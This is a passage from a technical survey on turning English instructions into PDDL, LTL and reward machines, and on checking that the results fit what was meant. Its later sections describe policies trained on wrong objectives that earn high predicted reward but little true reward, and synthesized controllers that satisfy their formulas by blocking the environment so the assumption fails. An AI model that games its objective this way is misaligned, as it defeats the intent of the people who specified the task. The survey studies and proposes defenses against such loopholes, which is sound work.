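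Comparing repeated answers would not have helped either. Sonnet 4.6's three attempts disagreed on only one of the 300 problems, although the benchmark marked about 60 of them wrong. As with the disputed spacecraft formulas, the reference did not reliably match what the English said.

### What remains of the headline figures

The 2024 test set had 15,943 problems, so the 3,086 faulty ones make up 19% of it. Even if GPT-4o failed all of them and would have passed them with correct text, its score would have risen only from 24.8% to about 44%. The share of files that were solvable would still exceed the share that were correct by 50 percentage points. The true effect may be smaller, because the Floor Tile example printed in the *Planetarium* paper gives the robot's position correctly, so the 2024 tests may have used an earlier version of the text.

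The faulty problems hardly change the results of Vyas and colleagues, who sampled from the full dataset, where such problems make up only 2%. The conclusion that models of that period wrote many solvable files for the wrong task still holds.

The faulty text makes much more difference for newer models. Sonnet 4.6 scored 79.7% on the 300 problems, but only 242 of them had usable text, and it got 239 of those right. Haiku 4.5 got 174 right, and the open model Qwen3-Coder 30B averaged about 46.

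In August 2026, Dantas and colleagues still cited an accuracy of 24.8% to 34.2% for translation into PDDL. That range is badly out of date for the strongest models, at least on short descriptions generated from templates. They also call checking specifications circular, because it requires another formalization that is already correct. The Floor Tile faults show that the English must also match the reference file, since even a correct file is of little use if the English describes something else.

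### Asking a model to find the error

Someone using a planner normally has no reference file, so an obvious alternative is to ask a language model whether the PDDL fits the description. *Text2World* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on domain files written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Errors in these files misstate the rules of the world rather than the goal. For example, if the action for unlocking a door doesn't require a key, the planner may return a plan that the robot can't carry out.

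The judging model classified 55.0% of the files correctly, compared with the 50% expected from flipping a coin. It found 45.0% of the faulty files, and only 56.2% of the files it flagged were faulty. Together with the other published scores, these figures imply that about half the files were faulty and that the model flagged 35% of the sound ones.

In September 2026, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, combined a model's judgement with several other checks. Their system accepts a problem file only if it passes all of these:

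- A parser can read it.
- It uses only the objects, facts and types that the files declare.
- A planner finds a plan, and VAL confirms it.
- A language model, the critic, judges that the file fits the English description.

If any check fails, the translator receives the diagnosis and tries again, up to twice. The reference files play no part in this process. Rosa and colleagues used them only afterwards, to see how many of the final files were correct. With GPT-4.1-mini as both translator and critic, the results on 60 Planetarium problems were:

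| | No example in the prompt | One example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted at first attempt | 20 | 31 |
| Accepted after repair | 30 | 35 |
| Equivalent to the reference at first attempt | 11 | 24 |
| Equivalent to the reference after repair | 16 | 25 |

Repair increased the number of accepted files more than the number of correct ones. Without an example, acceptances rose by ten and correct files by five. With an example, acceptances rose by four and correct files by one. At least 14 of the 30 accepted files in the first column were wrong, as were at least 12 of the 35 in the second.

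The critic was the only check that could compare the file with the request, and it was unreliable. Rosa and colleagues judged 24 files by hand and agreed with the critic on 13. The critic had accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. One rejected file described a crate as both clear and resting on another crate. The critic flagged this as a contradiction, but "clear" only means that nothing is on top of the crate.

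One of the wrongly accepted files was for a rover that had to collect a soil sample, send back the results and "minimize the recharge counter". The facts and goal in the file were correct, and it included the counter, starting at zero. But it left out the instruction to minimize the counter, so the planner could return a plan that delivered the soil data with any number of unnecessary recharges.

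Stronger models need the critic less, but they don't necessarily make the check better. When GPT-5.5 translated 59 Planetarium problems without an example, 55 files were correct at the first attempt. Repair raised the number of accepted files from 57 to 59, but the number of correct ones stayed at 55. For Claude Opus 4.7, repair raised the number of correct files from 58 to all 60. Claude's sample presumably contained none of the faulty Floor Tile texts, since no model can match the references for those.

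Results were less clear for problems with time and numbers, like the rover's. The system accepted between 93% and 100% of the two models' files, but only 7% to 25% matched the references. To match, a file had to contain the same facts and the same quantity to minimize as its reference, though object names could differ. This comparison therefore also counted harmless differences as mismatches. On Planetarium without an example, all of Opus 4.7's final files were equivalent to the references, but only 77% matched under this stricter comparison. The true error rate on the harder problems could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to more than 90%.

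### Repairs based on evidence

Vaccarino and colleagues built DRAGO, a system in which ordinary programs diagnose the errors and a language model only repairs them. It has three kinds of check for PDDL, the first of which compares the problem file with the domain file, much as the checker in the September study does.

The second looks for goals that no plan can reach. It begins with a simplified problem in which actions can make facts true but never make them false again. If a goal fact is unreachable even then, it is also unreachable in the real problem. A complete search, limited to ten seconds, can also prove that the goal facts cannot all be achieved together.

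The third check compares the file with the English description using only fixed rules. If the description mentions five blocks and the file declares four, DRAGO reports an error. It also notes names in the description that are missing from the file, though this alone doesn't trigger a repair.

When DRAGO finds an error, the language model proposes a new file. DRAGO keeps the new file only if it has fewer errors than the old one, no new kind of error, and at least as many goal facts. Without the requirement on goal facts, the model could repair an unsolvable problem by deleting the part of the goal that made it unsolvable.

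The comparison was with self-review, in which the model that wrote a file looks for errors and then rewrites it. The faulty Floor Tile texts limit every score in the table to 80.7%:

| Model | First attempt | After self-review | With DRAGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.7% | 70.3% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 61.2% | 60.9% | 69.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% | 58.7% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 15.2% | 8.0% | 16.3% |

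Across 2,400 comparisons, self-review corrected 159 wrong files and broke 254 correct ones, while DRAGO corrected 104 and broke 12. An unreliable reviewer does the most damage when the translator is good, because there is little left to correct. In one run, Sonnet 4.6 had 239 correct files and three errors that could have been fixed without changing the English. Self-review fixed two of those errors and broke 31 correct files.

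DRAGO's advantage comes mostly from leaving correct files unchanged. Of its 104 corrections, 80 were to Gemma's files, and it made few corrections to the other models' files. Haiku and Sonnet produced 187 wrong files in their main runs, all of which parsed and ran cleanly. Faulty texts account for 116 of these, and the other 71 were genuine errors that parsing and execution could not detect.

Vaccarino and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't detect a missing goal condition if the file still runs. The faulty three-block file, for example, declares three blocks as requested, uses only facts from the domain file and has a reachable goal, so DRAGO would find nothing to repair. Someone who reviewed the plan would see that block a never becomes part of the tower, unless block b started on block a.

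## Reward machines written by language models and the policies trained on them

A person can read the list of actions that a planner returns, but a learning agent's policy is usually a neural network, and the agent's behaviour is the only visible sign of its goal. The instruction also goes through more steps: from the sentence to an automaton and its propositions, from observations to labels, from labels to rewards, and from rewards to a policy. Each step uses the previous step's output as if it were correct.

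### What grounding costs

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLTL-Bench, a benchmark that scores the early steps separately. It covers a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and a set of traffic lights. One warehouse command mentions a "long chair" and a "glass for alcoholic beverage", but the correct formula has to use the names in the robot's software, bench and wine_glass.

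The benchmark divides the work into three steps. Lifting replaces each phrase about an action with a placeholder such as prop_1. Translation turns the shortened sentence into LTL. Grounding then replaces each placeholder with one of the conditions that the software defines. The table shows the best result for each step, and for the best complete system:

| Step | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
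|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting (overlap with the correct phrases) | 94.4% | 96.6% | 93.1% |
| Translation, given correct placeholders | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grounding, every proposition in the sentence correct | 68.6% | 51.4% | 13.0% |
| All steps together | 54.4% | 60.1% | 46.2% |

Two other systems did worse, and end-to-end accuracy ranged from 26.2% to 60.1%. Measuring only the translation step would have given the best system a perfect score.

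Oddly, the complete system scores higher than its own grounding step on two of the three sets, probably because the end-to-end scores almost exactly match the results of a different test, in which a formula passes if it holds on one example run and fails on another. A wrong formula can pass this test. For the delivery robot, if the good run visits the freezer and then the lab, and the bad run never reaches the lab, the mistranslation F freezer ∧ F lab passes. True accuracy may therefore be lower than the scores in the last row.

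The grounding scores come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, and current models would probably connect "long chair" with "bench" more often.

### Short commands usually produce the right machine

*RM-VLM* provides the best evidence that translation is safe for simple commands. Its language model, Gemma 4 31B, first writes the propositions for all the tasks in an environment and then a reward machine for each task. The paper tests twelve tasks in three simulated environments: a grid with coloured shapes, a robot arm with a drawer and a window, and a room with boxes and balls. A typical command is "Go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle."

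In ten runs per task, the generated machine matched an expert's machine 114 times out of 120. The other six were malformed, for example because two transitions could apply at once, and a program can detect such errors. When the researchers supplied the propositions, all 120 machines matched. The model therefore made no silent structural errors, even on a task with ordering rules for six objects. By contrast, GPT-4o got more than half of the long aerospace requirements wrong.

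If the 120 runs were independent, the absence of silent errors would put their true rate below about 2.5%, with 95% confidence. Ten runs of the same command are not independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. The strength of the evidence also depends on how the researchers compared the machines. They checked the minimal sequences of events, up to 15 steps long, that complete each task. If "minimal" means only that a sequence stops when the task is done, the comparison would expose a machine that ignored a ban on triangles. If it also means that a sequence contains no unnecessary events, such a machine could pass, because no task with that ban requires a triangle.

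The prompt, which contributed a good deal to the result, tells the model to write a separate machine for each independent part of a task. For "Open both the drawer and the window", one machine tracks the drawer from locked to unlocked to open, and another does the same for the window. An ordinary program then combines them into a nine-state machine that accepts the two parts in any order.

When the researchers asked for a single machine instead, the same model matched the expert's in only 87 of 120 runs. It failed every time on three robot-arm tasks that can be done in several orders. *RM-VLM* doesn't say whether the 33 failures were malformed or well formed but wrong. A machine that required the drawer before the window would be well formed but stricter than the task, so the silent errors could be among these failures.

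The prompt also specifies details that the English task description leaves out. For the room with boxes and balls, it includes a rule that when a task has a strict order, picking up anything except the next expected object should end the episode in failure. Someone who asks for the red box and then the green box may not mind if the robot picks up a ball in between. Anyone who uses the method in a new environment has to write new rules of this kind, and a bad rule could affect every reward machine generated with that prompt.

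An earlier test did find silent structural errors. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, asked GPT-4o and o3 to write reward machines for four tasks on a similar grid, five times each. All 20 of o3's machines were correct, as were 15 of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's other five were for the six-object task, in which the agent must visit both red objects before the blue ones and both blue objects before the green ones. Each of these five had a single wrong transition that changed the reward.

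The correct machine for this task has 10 states and 18 transitions. One natural design uses 12 transitions to record progress and six to end the episode when the agent reaches a colour too early. Suppose one of those six is missing, so nothing happens when the agent crosses a green object at the start. The agent can then take a shortcut across green, visit everything in the right order afterwards and still collect the full reward. Li and colleagues don't report which transitions were wrong, but such a fault would affect behaviour only on maps where the shortcut exists.

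Gemma 4 31B wrote a correct machine for the same task in all ten runs when it received the colours and shapes as propositions, and in all ten runs when it also had to write the propositions.

### What the vision model gets wrong

Once the machine is right, the agent still has to recognize the events in it. In *RM-VLM*, Gemma also acts as the labelling function, answering one yes-or-no question about each image. Its accuracy on the robot-arm images varied widely:

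| Proposition | Images in which it is true | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The drawer is unlocked | 51.8% | 98.3% |
| The window is unlocked | 54.5% | 97.0% |
| The cube is in the drawer | 17.0% | 99.3% |
| The drawer is open | 31.9% | 74.6% |
| The window is fully open | 36.1% | 59.0% |

The locks are easy because a locked handle turns red. The window is so difficult that the vision model did worse than a program that always answers "no", which would have been right for 63.9% of the images.

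The researchers trained a small network on Gemma's labels and used it to label the images during evaluation. On the grid, this raised accuracy from 99.6% to almost 100%, probably because Gemma's errors were scattered and the network learned the general pattern. For the open window, accuracy stayed at about 58%. A network trained on consistently wrong labels reproduces the errors, just as translating a misleading sentence again repeats the misreading.

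The next table compares three ways of training on the robot-arm tasks. In the first, the agent treats every label as true. In the second, it keeps a probability for each state of the machine. In the third, it receives the true labels from the simulator. The numbers are the share of episodes in which the robot completed the task:

| Task | Labels treated as true | Probability over states | True labels |
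|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and the window | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

"Close+Lock", in the second row, is the only task in which the agent has to recognize a closed drawer and a closed window. The last two columns use the same correct reward machine, so the drop from 0.97 to 0.53 comes from the labels, and checking the translation would find no error.

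How much bad labels limit performance depends on the learning algorithm, however. With the same labels, a different algorithm reached 0.92 on Close+Lock. It did worse than the first algorithm on the two cube tasks, with 0.61 against 0.87 and 0.47 against 0.73. A team that saw 0.92 might reasonably conclude that its labels were fine, and then get a poor result after changing the algorithm.

### How one wrong label spreads

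A reward machine's state records what has happened so far, so mistakes can persist in it. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe the simplest way to use uncertain labels, which they call "naive". The agent updates its estimate of the machine's state by applying the latest label to its previous estimate. If one label is wrong, the estimate may be wrong from then on, even if every later label is right.

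*RM-VLM* measured the effect by deliberately corrupting true labels on the grid. At an error rate of 2% per proposition per step, the chance that at least one of the five propositions is wrong is about 10% at a given step (1 − 0.98⁵) and about 95% over 30 steps. Many of these errors make no difference, because no transition from the machine's current state depends on that colour or shape. Even so, naive tracking put the machine in the wrong state in 46% of episodes on the six-object task and 37% on a task with a ban on triangles.

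| Labels flipped | Six objects, naive | Six objects, probabilities | No triangles, naive | No triangles, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 0.5% | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 2% | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.79 |

On the six-object task, a naive agent loses nearly half of its successes even when the labelling function is 98% accurate. An agent that keeps probabilities recovers more than half of that loss.

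### Keeping a probability for each state

The method weighs every possible explanation for what the vision model reports. *RM-VLM* illustrates this with a machine whose only step is to reach a red object. The agent begins certain that it is in the starting state. The vision model then reports "red" but no shape. Every object on the grid has both a colour and a shape, so the report must contain at least one error.

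In the example, the vision model recognizes a true proposition 90% of the time and wrongly reports a false one 5% of the time. The agent takes each possible situation, multiplies its probability before the report by the chance that it would produce this report, and compares the results:

| Situation | Probability before the report | Chance of the report "red" alone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty cell | 58/64 | 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.041 | 0.0369 |
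| Green or blue object | 4/64 | 0.05 × 0.1² × 0.95² ≈ 0.0005 | 0.00003 |
| Red object | 2/64 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.077 | 0.0024 |

A red object accounts for 0.0024 of a total of about 0.0393, so the probability that the agent has finished the task is 6%. A naive agent would have moved to the final state and collected the full reward. If the vision model had reported "red" and "circle" together, the probability would have been 84%, because two false alarms at once are unlikely.

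The agent carries these probabilities into the next step, where it repeats the calculation for every state it might be in. Its reward at each step is the change in its expected total reward so far. The false alarm therefore gives a reward of about 0.06 instead of 1. The policy receives the probabilities along with the image, so the agent can learn to behave differently when its state is uncertain.

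On the robot-arm tasks, the machine has extra states that record whether the drawer and the window are unlocked. If the vision model labels the drawer as open while the machine is probably still in its "locked" state, the label has little effect. The lock labels are about 98% accurate, so they compensate for the poor "open" labels. This explains how the agent could open both the drawer and the window in 98% of episodes despite such unreliable window labels.

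The calculation needs an error rate for each proposition, and the researchers estimated these from episodes with true labels. The rates need not be exact when few labels are wrong. On the six-object task with 2% of labels flipped, assuming double the true rate reduced success by only 0.02. With 5% flipped, the same mistake reduced it from 0.52 to zero, because the agent became too unsure of its progress to learn anything.

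Probabilities can also make the agent overconfident. Li and colleagues' 2024 paper gives the example of a mining robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot can't reliably tell gold from pyrite. For one cell that contains only pyrite, it estimates a 60% chance of gold. If the robot treats each dig there as a new and independent chance, five digs raise its belief that it has gold to

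1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99

The cell still contains no gold, but the robot heads for the depot almost certain of success. Its five estimates all repeat the same mistake. Li and colleagues propose training a model to estimate the reward machine's state from everything the agent has observed so far. Such a model can learn that digging again in the same cell provides no new evidence.

Labels in the *RM-VLM* experiment were flipped independently, which is the easier case. A camera that always mistakes a half-open window for a closed one would repeat the same error, more like the pyrite. Even with independent errors, a simpler form of probability tracking without the knowledge about colours and shapes failed completely on the six-object task at a 2% error rate. The naive method succeeded in 55% of episodes under the same conditions. *RM-VLM* attributes the failure to a belief that spreads too widely over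 the machine's states.

In Li and colleagues' study, the robot receives its true reward throughout training and is uncertain only about its own progress. They prove that the choice of labelling model then has no effect on which behaviour is optimal. In *RM-VLM*, by contrast, the labels also determine the reward, so a consistent labelling error changes the goal.

### Training on one objective and scoring on another

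The most direct way to measure the harm from a silent error would be to train policies on reward machines written by a language model, then score those policies by what the person meant. *RM-VLM* scores the robot on the intended task, but it trains policies with machines and propositions from experts, not with any of the 120 generated machines.

For the 114 that matched, this may matter little, since an equivalent machine gives the same rewards for the same events. But the propositions can differ. On the grid, Gemma wrote one proposition for each of the six objects, while the experts wrote propositions for three colours and two shapes. The vision model would then have to answer different questions, perhaps with different accuracy.

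*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* trains agents on rewards they calculate themselves, then scores the agents with the true labels. The researchers wrote the reward machines by hand, and a neural network learned the labelling function from recorded episodes. On the grid, the agents visited three triangles in order in every test episode and earned an average of 0.94 out of 1 on the six-object task. They earned 0.61 on a harder task, in which a robot arm had to reveal a green box and lift it.

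For comparison, Li and colleagues included a method that replaces the reward machine and labels with a single network that predicts the reward directly. On the robot-arm tasks, its policy earned a high predicted reward but almost no true reward. In the delivery robot example, this corresponds to a high reported rate r and a true rate s close to zero. The objective was wrong because the network was poorly trained, so the experiment does not measure how often translators make such errors. It does show that a policy trained on a wrong objective can earn almost no true reward while the agent's own training curve looks excellent throughout.

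*ARM-FM* trains policies on generated reward machines. GPT-4o wrote most of them, along with Python code for the labelling functions. A second model criticizes each draft over several rounds, and a person can approve the result or ask for changes. In one experiment, an agent in a world similar to Minecraft had to mine a diamond, which first requires wood, stone and iron. The environment rewarded only the diamond, and an ordinary learning agent made very little progress. With extra rewards from the generated machine, the agent consistently completed the whole sequence.

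The agent's reward is the sum of the environment's reward and the machine's, which gives some protection against a bad machine. Suppose the delivery robot learns from the mistranslated machine, but the environment also gives a reward of 1 for a correct delivery. With the same discount of 0.95 per step, going to the lab first earns 0.70 from the machine and nothing from the environment. Going to the freezer first earns 0.57 from each, or 1.14 in total, so the robot learns the right order.

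This protection would fail if the correct route were at least 14 steps longer than the wrong one. Discounting would then cut the longer route's value by more than half, and the robot would again prefer the wrong order. *ARM-FM* guarantees that the extra rewards preserve the best policy for the original task, but only for well-designed machines.

*ARM-FM* measured translation quality on a larger scale by having several open models write reward machines for 1,000 grid tasks and another language model judge them. The judge reads the same sentence as the translator and may misread it in the same way. In *Text2World*, the judge did little better than chance at spotting faulty files, though these were planning files rather than reward machines. A diamond in the agent's inventory is stronger evidence than either model's judgment, but this check is available only because someone had already programmed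 the environment to recognize success.

### When the environment's reward exposes a wrong machine

In *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024) use the environment's reward to check the language model's output. GPT-3.5 Turbo writes an automaton that describes which sequences of events might earn a reward. In their driving example, the car must reach an intersection and turn right when the light is green and no car or pedestrian is in the way. The learning algorithm uses the automaton as a guide while it infers a reward machine from experience. In two case studies, the guidance made learning 30% faster.

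After each episode, the algorithm compares the reward its current machine predicts with the reward the environment gave. If they differ, it stores the episode as a counterexample and learns a new machine that accounts for it. It also queries GPT for a new automaton if the environment has rewarded a sequence that the previous automaton ruled out. It can query GPT only a limited number of times, and after that it learns from experience alone.

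This procedure handles the two kinds of error differently. Suppose the environment rewards the delivery robot for a correct delivery, but the language model writes an automaton for F(freezer ∧ X lab), which requires the robot to be at the lab one step after the freezer. The robot eventually reaches the lab five steps after the freezer and receives a reward that the automaton had ruled out. The algorithm then adds this run to the prompt and has the language model write a new automaton.

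The formula F freezer ∧ F lab would never trigger such a request, because it accepts every run that the environment rewards. The learned machine corrects the error instead. If it predicts a reward for going to the lab first and the environment gives none, that run is a counterexample for the algorithm. The automaton remains too weak, but it no longer determines what the robot learns.

A learning agent has an advantage over a planner here. On the map where the freezer is nearer, a planner always goes there first, so its behavior never reveals the error. An agent that explores will sometimes go to the lab first and receive no reward for it.

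All of this requires an environment that already rewards what the person wants. The language model then only helps the agent reach a goal defined elsewhere. If the translated machine is the only source of reward, exploration will never produce a counterexample, because the predicted rewards and the rewards the agent receives come from the same machine and always match.

Label errors complicate the comparison further. If the robot collects coffee and the detector misses it, but the environment still gives the reward, the correct machine appears to be wrong. Even a very good detector leaves some doubt. Parac and colleagues consider one that is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. Only two of the 108 squares in their office have coffee, so false alarms from the other squares are common. When the detector reports coffee, there is only a 65% chance that it is really there.

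Their system, Prob-IRM, therefore judges a machine by its average error over many episodes rather than by a single mismatch. The error for each episode is the negative logarithm of the probability that the machine assigned to the actual outcome. If the agent completed the task, for example, the error is 0.43 if the machine gave that outcome a probability of 0.65, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. When the average error passes a threshold, Prob-IRM learns a new machine, and adopts it only if it fits the recorded episodes better than the old one.

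Parac and colleagues assume that the system knows for certain whether each episode succeeded, and suggest that a human supervisor could provide this information. For the delivery robot, someone at the lab could simply note whether it arrived with the sample. The supervisor doesn't need to know any logic or read the formula, but does need to see some deliveries in which the robot goes to the wrong place first.

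## Controllers that satisfy a formula by defeating its assumption

A controller can also go wrong even when the formula translates the sentence faithfully. This happens in reactive synthesis, where a program computes a controller for a system that shares its surroundings with people, doors or other machines. The program takes one set of formulas, the assumptions A, describing what the surroundings (the "environment") will do, and another, the guarantees G, describing what the controller must achieve. It then searches for a controller that achieves G in every environment that satisfies A. Engineers usually write this task as A → G.

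An implication is false in only one of four cases:

| | A holds | A fails |
|---|---|---|
| G holds | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| G fails | Violated | Satisfied |

A controller that can make A fail can satisfy the formula without achieving G. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a football coach who promises to win a match as long as no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise without winning by injuring a player.

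### A robot that blocks the obstacle

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) demonstrates the problem in a maze with two rows of three cells. Walls separate the rows on the left and right, so the only way from one row to the other is through the middle column.

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's goal | | Obstacle's goal |
| Obstacle's goal and start | | Robot's goal and start |

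The obstacle is another robot, which the controller can't command. Each of them moves at most one cell per turn and never into an occupied cell, and the obstacle moves first. The robot must visit both of its goals again and again, which LTL expresses as GF ("always eventually"). It couldn't do this if the obstacle stood in the middle column forever, so the formula assumes that the obstacle also keeps visiting its own two goals:

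(GF obstacle at lower left ∧ GF obstacle at upper right) → (GF robot at upper left ∧ GF robot at lower right)

The robot can do its job by taking turns with the obstacle. It waits in the lower right until the obstacle has gone up, moves into the lower middle cell, and waits again until the obstacle reaches the upper right. The path to the upper left is then clear, and the two return the same way.

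The synthesis tool slugs produced a different controller. If the obstacle goes up through the middle, the robot moves into the lower left and stays there, so the obstacle can never visit that cell again. If the obstacle waits at the start, the robot steps into the middle column and stays there, which traps the obstacle in its corner. In both cases the assumption fails, which makes the formula true even though the robot never visits the upper left.

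The earlier checks would find nothing wrong. The formula is neither a contradiction nor a tautology, a second translator would probably write the same one, and a model checker would confirm that the controller satisfies it. This differs from an ordinary vacuous pass because the controller itself makes the formula's condition false.

People, not a language model, wrote this formula. Majumdar and colleagues say that tools such as slugs "regularly" produce controllers of this kind, and in their tests the standard algorithm blocked the obstacle in all five maze sizes. Students run into the problem too. In *Using Reactive Synthesis*, Ma'ayan and Maoz (2023) followed 20 students who wrote 88 specifications for robots and traffic lights over a semester. They list this loophole, known as non-well-separation, among the main difficulties that keep reactive synthesis from fulfilling its promise.

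### Why the algorithm blocks

The slugs tool works with GR(1), a restricted part of LTL. A GR(1) formula can contain starting conditions, rules for each step, and conditions that must hold infinitely often. These restrictions make synthesis much faster than for LTL in general.

Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015) explain in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* how the standard GR(1) algorithm produces controllers that block the environment. It works backwards from the robot's goals and collects positions from which the robot can win. In some of them, the robot may wait for as long as the environment has not done what A requires. The algorithm doesn't distinguish between waiting for a door to open and holding it shut, and it doesn't favour a move towards the goal even when one is available.

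The door example from Ehlers and colleagues needs only two reasonable assumptions: the door is open again and again, and it never opens while the robot stands close to it on the inside. If the robot stands there forever, the environment cannot satisfy both. An engineer could add an exception for this case, but Ehlers and colleagues argue that such cases can be numerous and hard to find.

### "Assuming A, do G"

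Instructions with an assumption lead naturally to this kind of formula. Consider the requirement "Assuming that requests keep coming, and that nobody repeats a request before it is granted, grant every request eventually." With r for a request and g for a grant, Bloem and colleagues' 2014 paper writes it as

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → F g)

A controller can satisfy this formula by never granting a request. After the first request, the client breaks the second assumption if it asks again and the first if it never does.

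GR(1) tools interpret the implication more strictly, which helps in some cases. The controller must satisfy its own step-by-step rules for as long as the environment satisfies its rules. If the requirement were that a grant must follow at the next step, this would rule out the controller that never grants. With "eventually", that controller doesn't break a rule at any particular step, so it is still allowed.

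There seems to be no published case in which a language model translated a sentence into such an implication and the resulting controller defeated the assumption. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) uses the same implication, but its software infers formulas from recorded behaviour rather than from English sentences.

*Natural Synthesis* (2026) is the closest test of machine translation. Gemini 3.1 Pro translated 57 English descriptions of hardware circuits into specifications and then designed the circuits. On average over three runs, software proved that about nine translations were equivalent to the reference specifications and about nine were not. About 13 more had syntax errors, and the comparison ran out of time or memory on the rest.

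About 34 circuits satisfied the translated specification, but only about 26 of these also passed the check against the reference. The rest, roughly one in four, didn't pass, although the model checker may have run out of time on some of them. The published totals don't show whether any of these circuits defeated an assumption. A model checker that tests only A → G would accept a circuit that defeats A, whether a language model or a conventional algorithm designed it.

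### Finding the loophole

This loophole, unlike a silent error, can be found without knowing what the person meant. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) include a test for it in software that builds robot controllers from template-generated specifications. The test replaces the guarantees with an impossible goal and searches again for a controller. A controller can satisfy the altered specification only by making the assumption A fail, so if the search finds one, the loophole exists.

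The test doesn't show whether a particular controller uses the loophole, and Conner and colleagues treat its result as a warning. A second program inspects the finished controller for states from which the robot can no longer reach its goal. One way of writing the assumption about retried actions produced some controllers that satisfied their formulas but could enter a cycle from which the robot could not reach its goal. The software won't deploy a controller with a confirmed fault of this kind. A similar inspection would find the fault in the maze robot that settles in the lower left.

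A stricter test is whether the environment can satisfy A no matter what the controller does. Any formula that passes is safe from the loophole, but Bloem and colleagues (2014) consider the condition rather strong. It would reject the maze, where the robot always has some way to block the obstacle, even though a sensible controller exists.

### Why rewriting the formula is not enough

The obvious repairs to A → G don't work in the maze. No controller can satisfy G alone, because the obstacle might stand in the middle column forever. Requiring A ∧ G makes the robot responsible for the obstacle's trips, and the robot can't force the obstacle to move.

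The person wants a robot that achieves G whenever A holds and always leaves the obstacle able to satisfy A. Majumdar and colleagues point out that no LTL formula can express the second requirement. An LTL formula is true or false of a single run, and a single run doesn't show what else could have happened.

For example, consider two possible robots, each waiting in the lower left while the obstacle stays in the upper right forever. The first would leave as soon as the obstacle started to come down, and the second would never leave. Only the second is blocking the obstacle, but because the obstacle never moves, both robots produce the same run, and any LTL formula must be true for both or false for both.

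Even a perfect translator can't produce an LTL formula that captures the whole intent, so both main remedies change the synthesis algorithm rather than the translation.

### Controllers that leave the environment a way out

Ehlers and colleagues call a controller cooperative if the environment can still satisfy all the assumptions from every point in every run. Their algorithm first removes any move that would leave the environment without a legal move. It then keeps a waiting position only if some path leads from it towards the controller's goal. Finally, it requires a path from every winning position to each of the environment's goals. The resulting controller works through its own goals and the environment's goals in turn, giving the environment a chance to reach each of its own.

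On a maze of 32 by 32 cells, the standard method took about 28 seconds and the cooperative one about 464. Memory use rose from 205 to 590 megabytes. A cooperative controller may not exist, for example if the environment can always reach a position where it has no legal move. Ehlers and colleagues suggest starting with an ordinary controller then, and switching to a cooperative one if the system reaches a position that allows it.

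Majumdar and colleagues impose nearly the same requirement, but only for the things that the environment must do again and again. Their algorithm accepts a waiting position only if some possible move leads from it towards a goal of the robot or the obstacle. In the worst case, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of positions, as in the standard algorithm. In practice it was slower and produced much larger controllers:

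| Maze | Standard algorithm, which blocks the obstacle | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 columns, 2 rows | 10 states, under 1 second | 46 states, under 1 second |
| 3 columns, 20 rows | 64 states, 21 seconds | 5,799 states, 201 seconds |
| 63 columns, 2 rows | 397 states, under 1 second | 14,259 states, 32 seconds |

Much of the difference in size arises because doing the job takes more states than blocking the obstacle. When Majumdar and colleagues let the obstacle jump over the robot, so that blocking no longer worked, the standard algorithm's controller for the 20-row maze needed 3,926 states instead of 64. The new algorithm's controller needed 6,000. An engineer who chose the smallest controller, or the one that took the least time to compute, would have picked the one that blocks the obstacle.

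*Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) presents another method for building GR(1) controllers that never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, along with faster ways to detect the loophole.

*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) ranks controllers for general LTL formulas by how cooperative they are. In its example, an IT company promises to repair or replace a customer's broken computer, on the assumption that traffic jams on the way eventually clear. The least cooperative company blocks the road itself and does nothing. A better one sends a technician and leaves the road open. Another delivers a new computer every time, which keeps the promise regardless of traffic. The method looks for the best achievable level and moves to a better one if the environment's behaviour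 allows it. Its running time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, as in ordinary LTL synthesis.

### What the writer has to supply

The GR(1) methods add little work, because GR(1) tools already require the writer of the formulas to list assumptions and guarantees separately. With the method for general LTL, the writer may also have to choose between levels that neither include nor exclude each other. For example, one controller might always achieve G but obstruct the environment, while another achieves G only when A holds but leaves the environment free to satisfy A.

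The division into assumptions and guarantees now affects behaviour, and an equivalence check can't show whether a translator has divided the formula correctly. For example, the formula "if the obstacle keeps visiting the lower left, then, if it also keeps visiting the upper right, the robot must keep visiting its goals" is logically equivalent to the original maze formula, but a translator might list only the first condition as an assumption and leave the second inside the guarantee.

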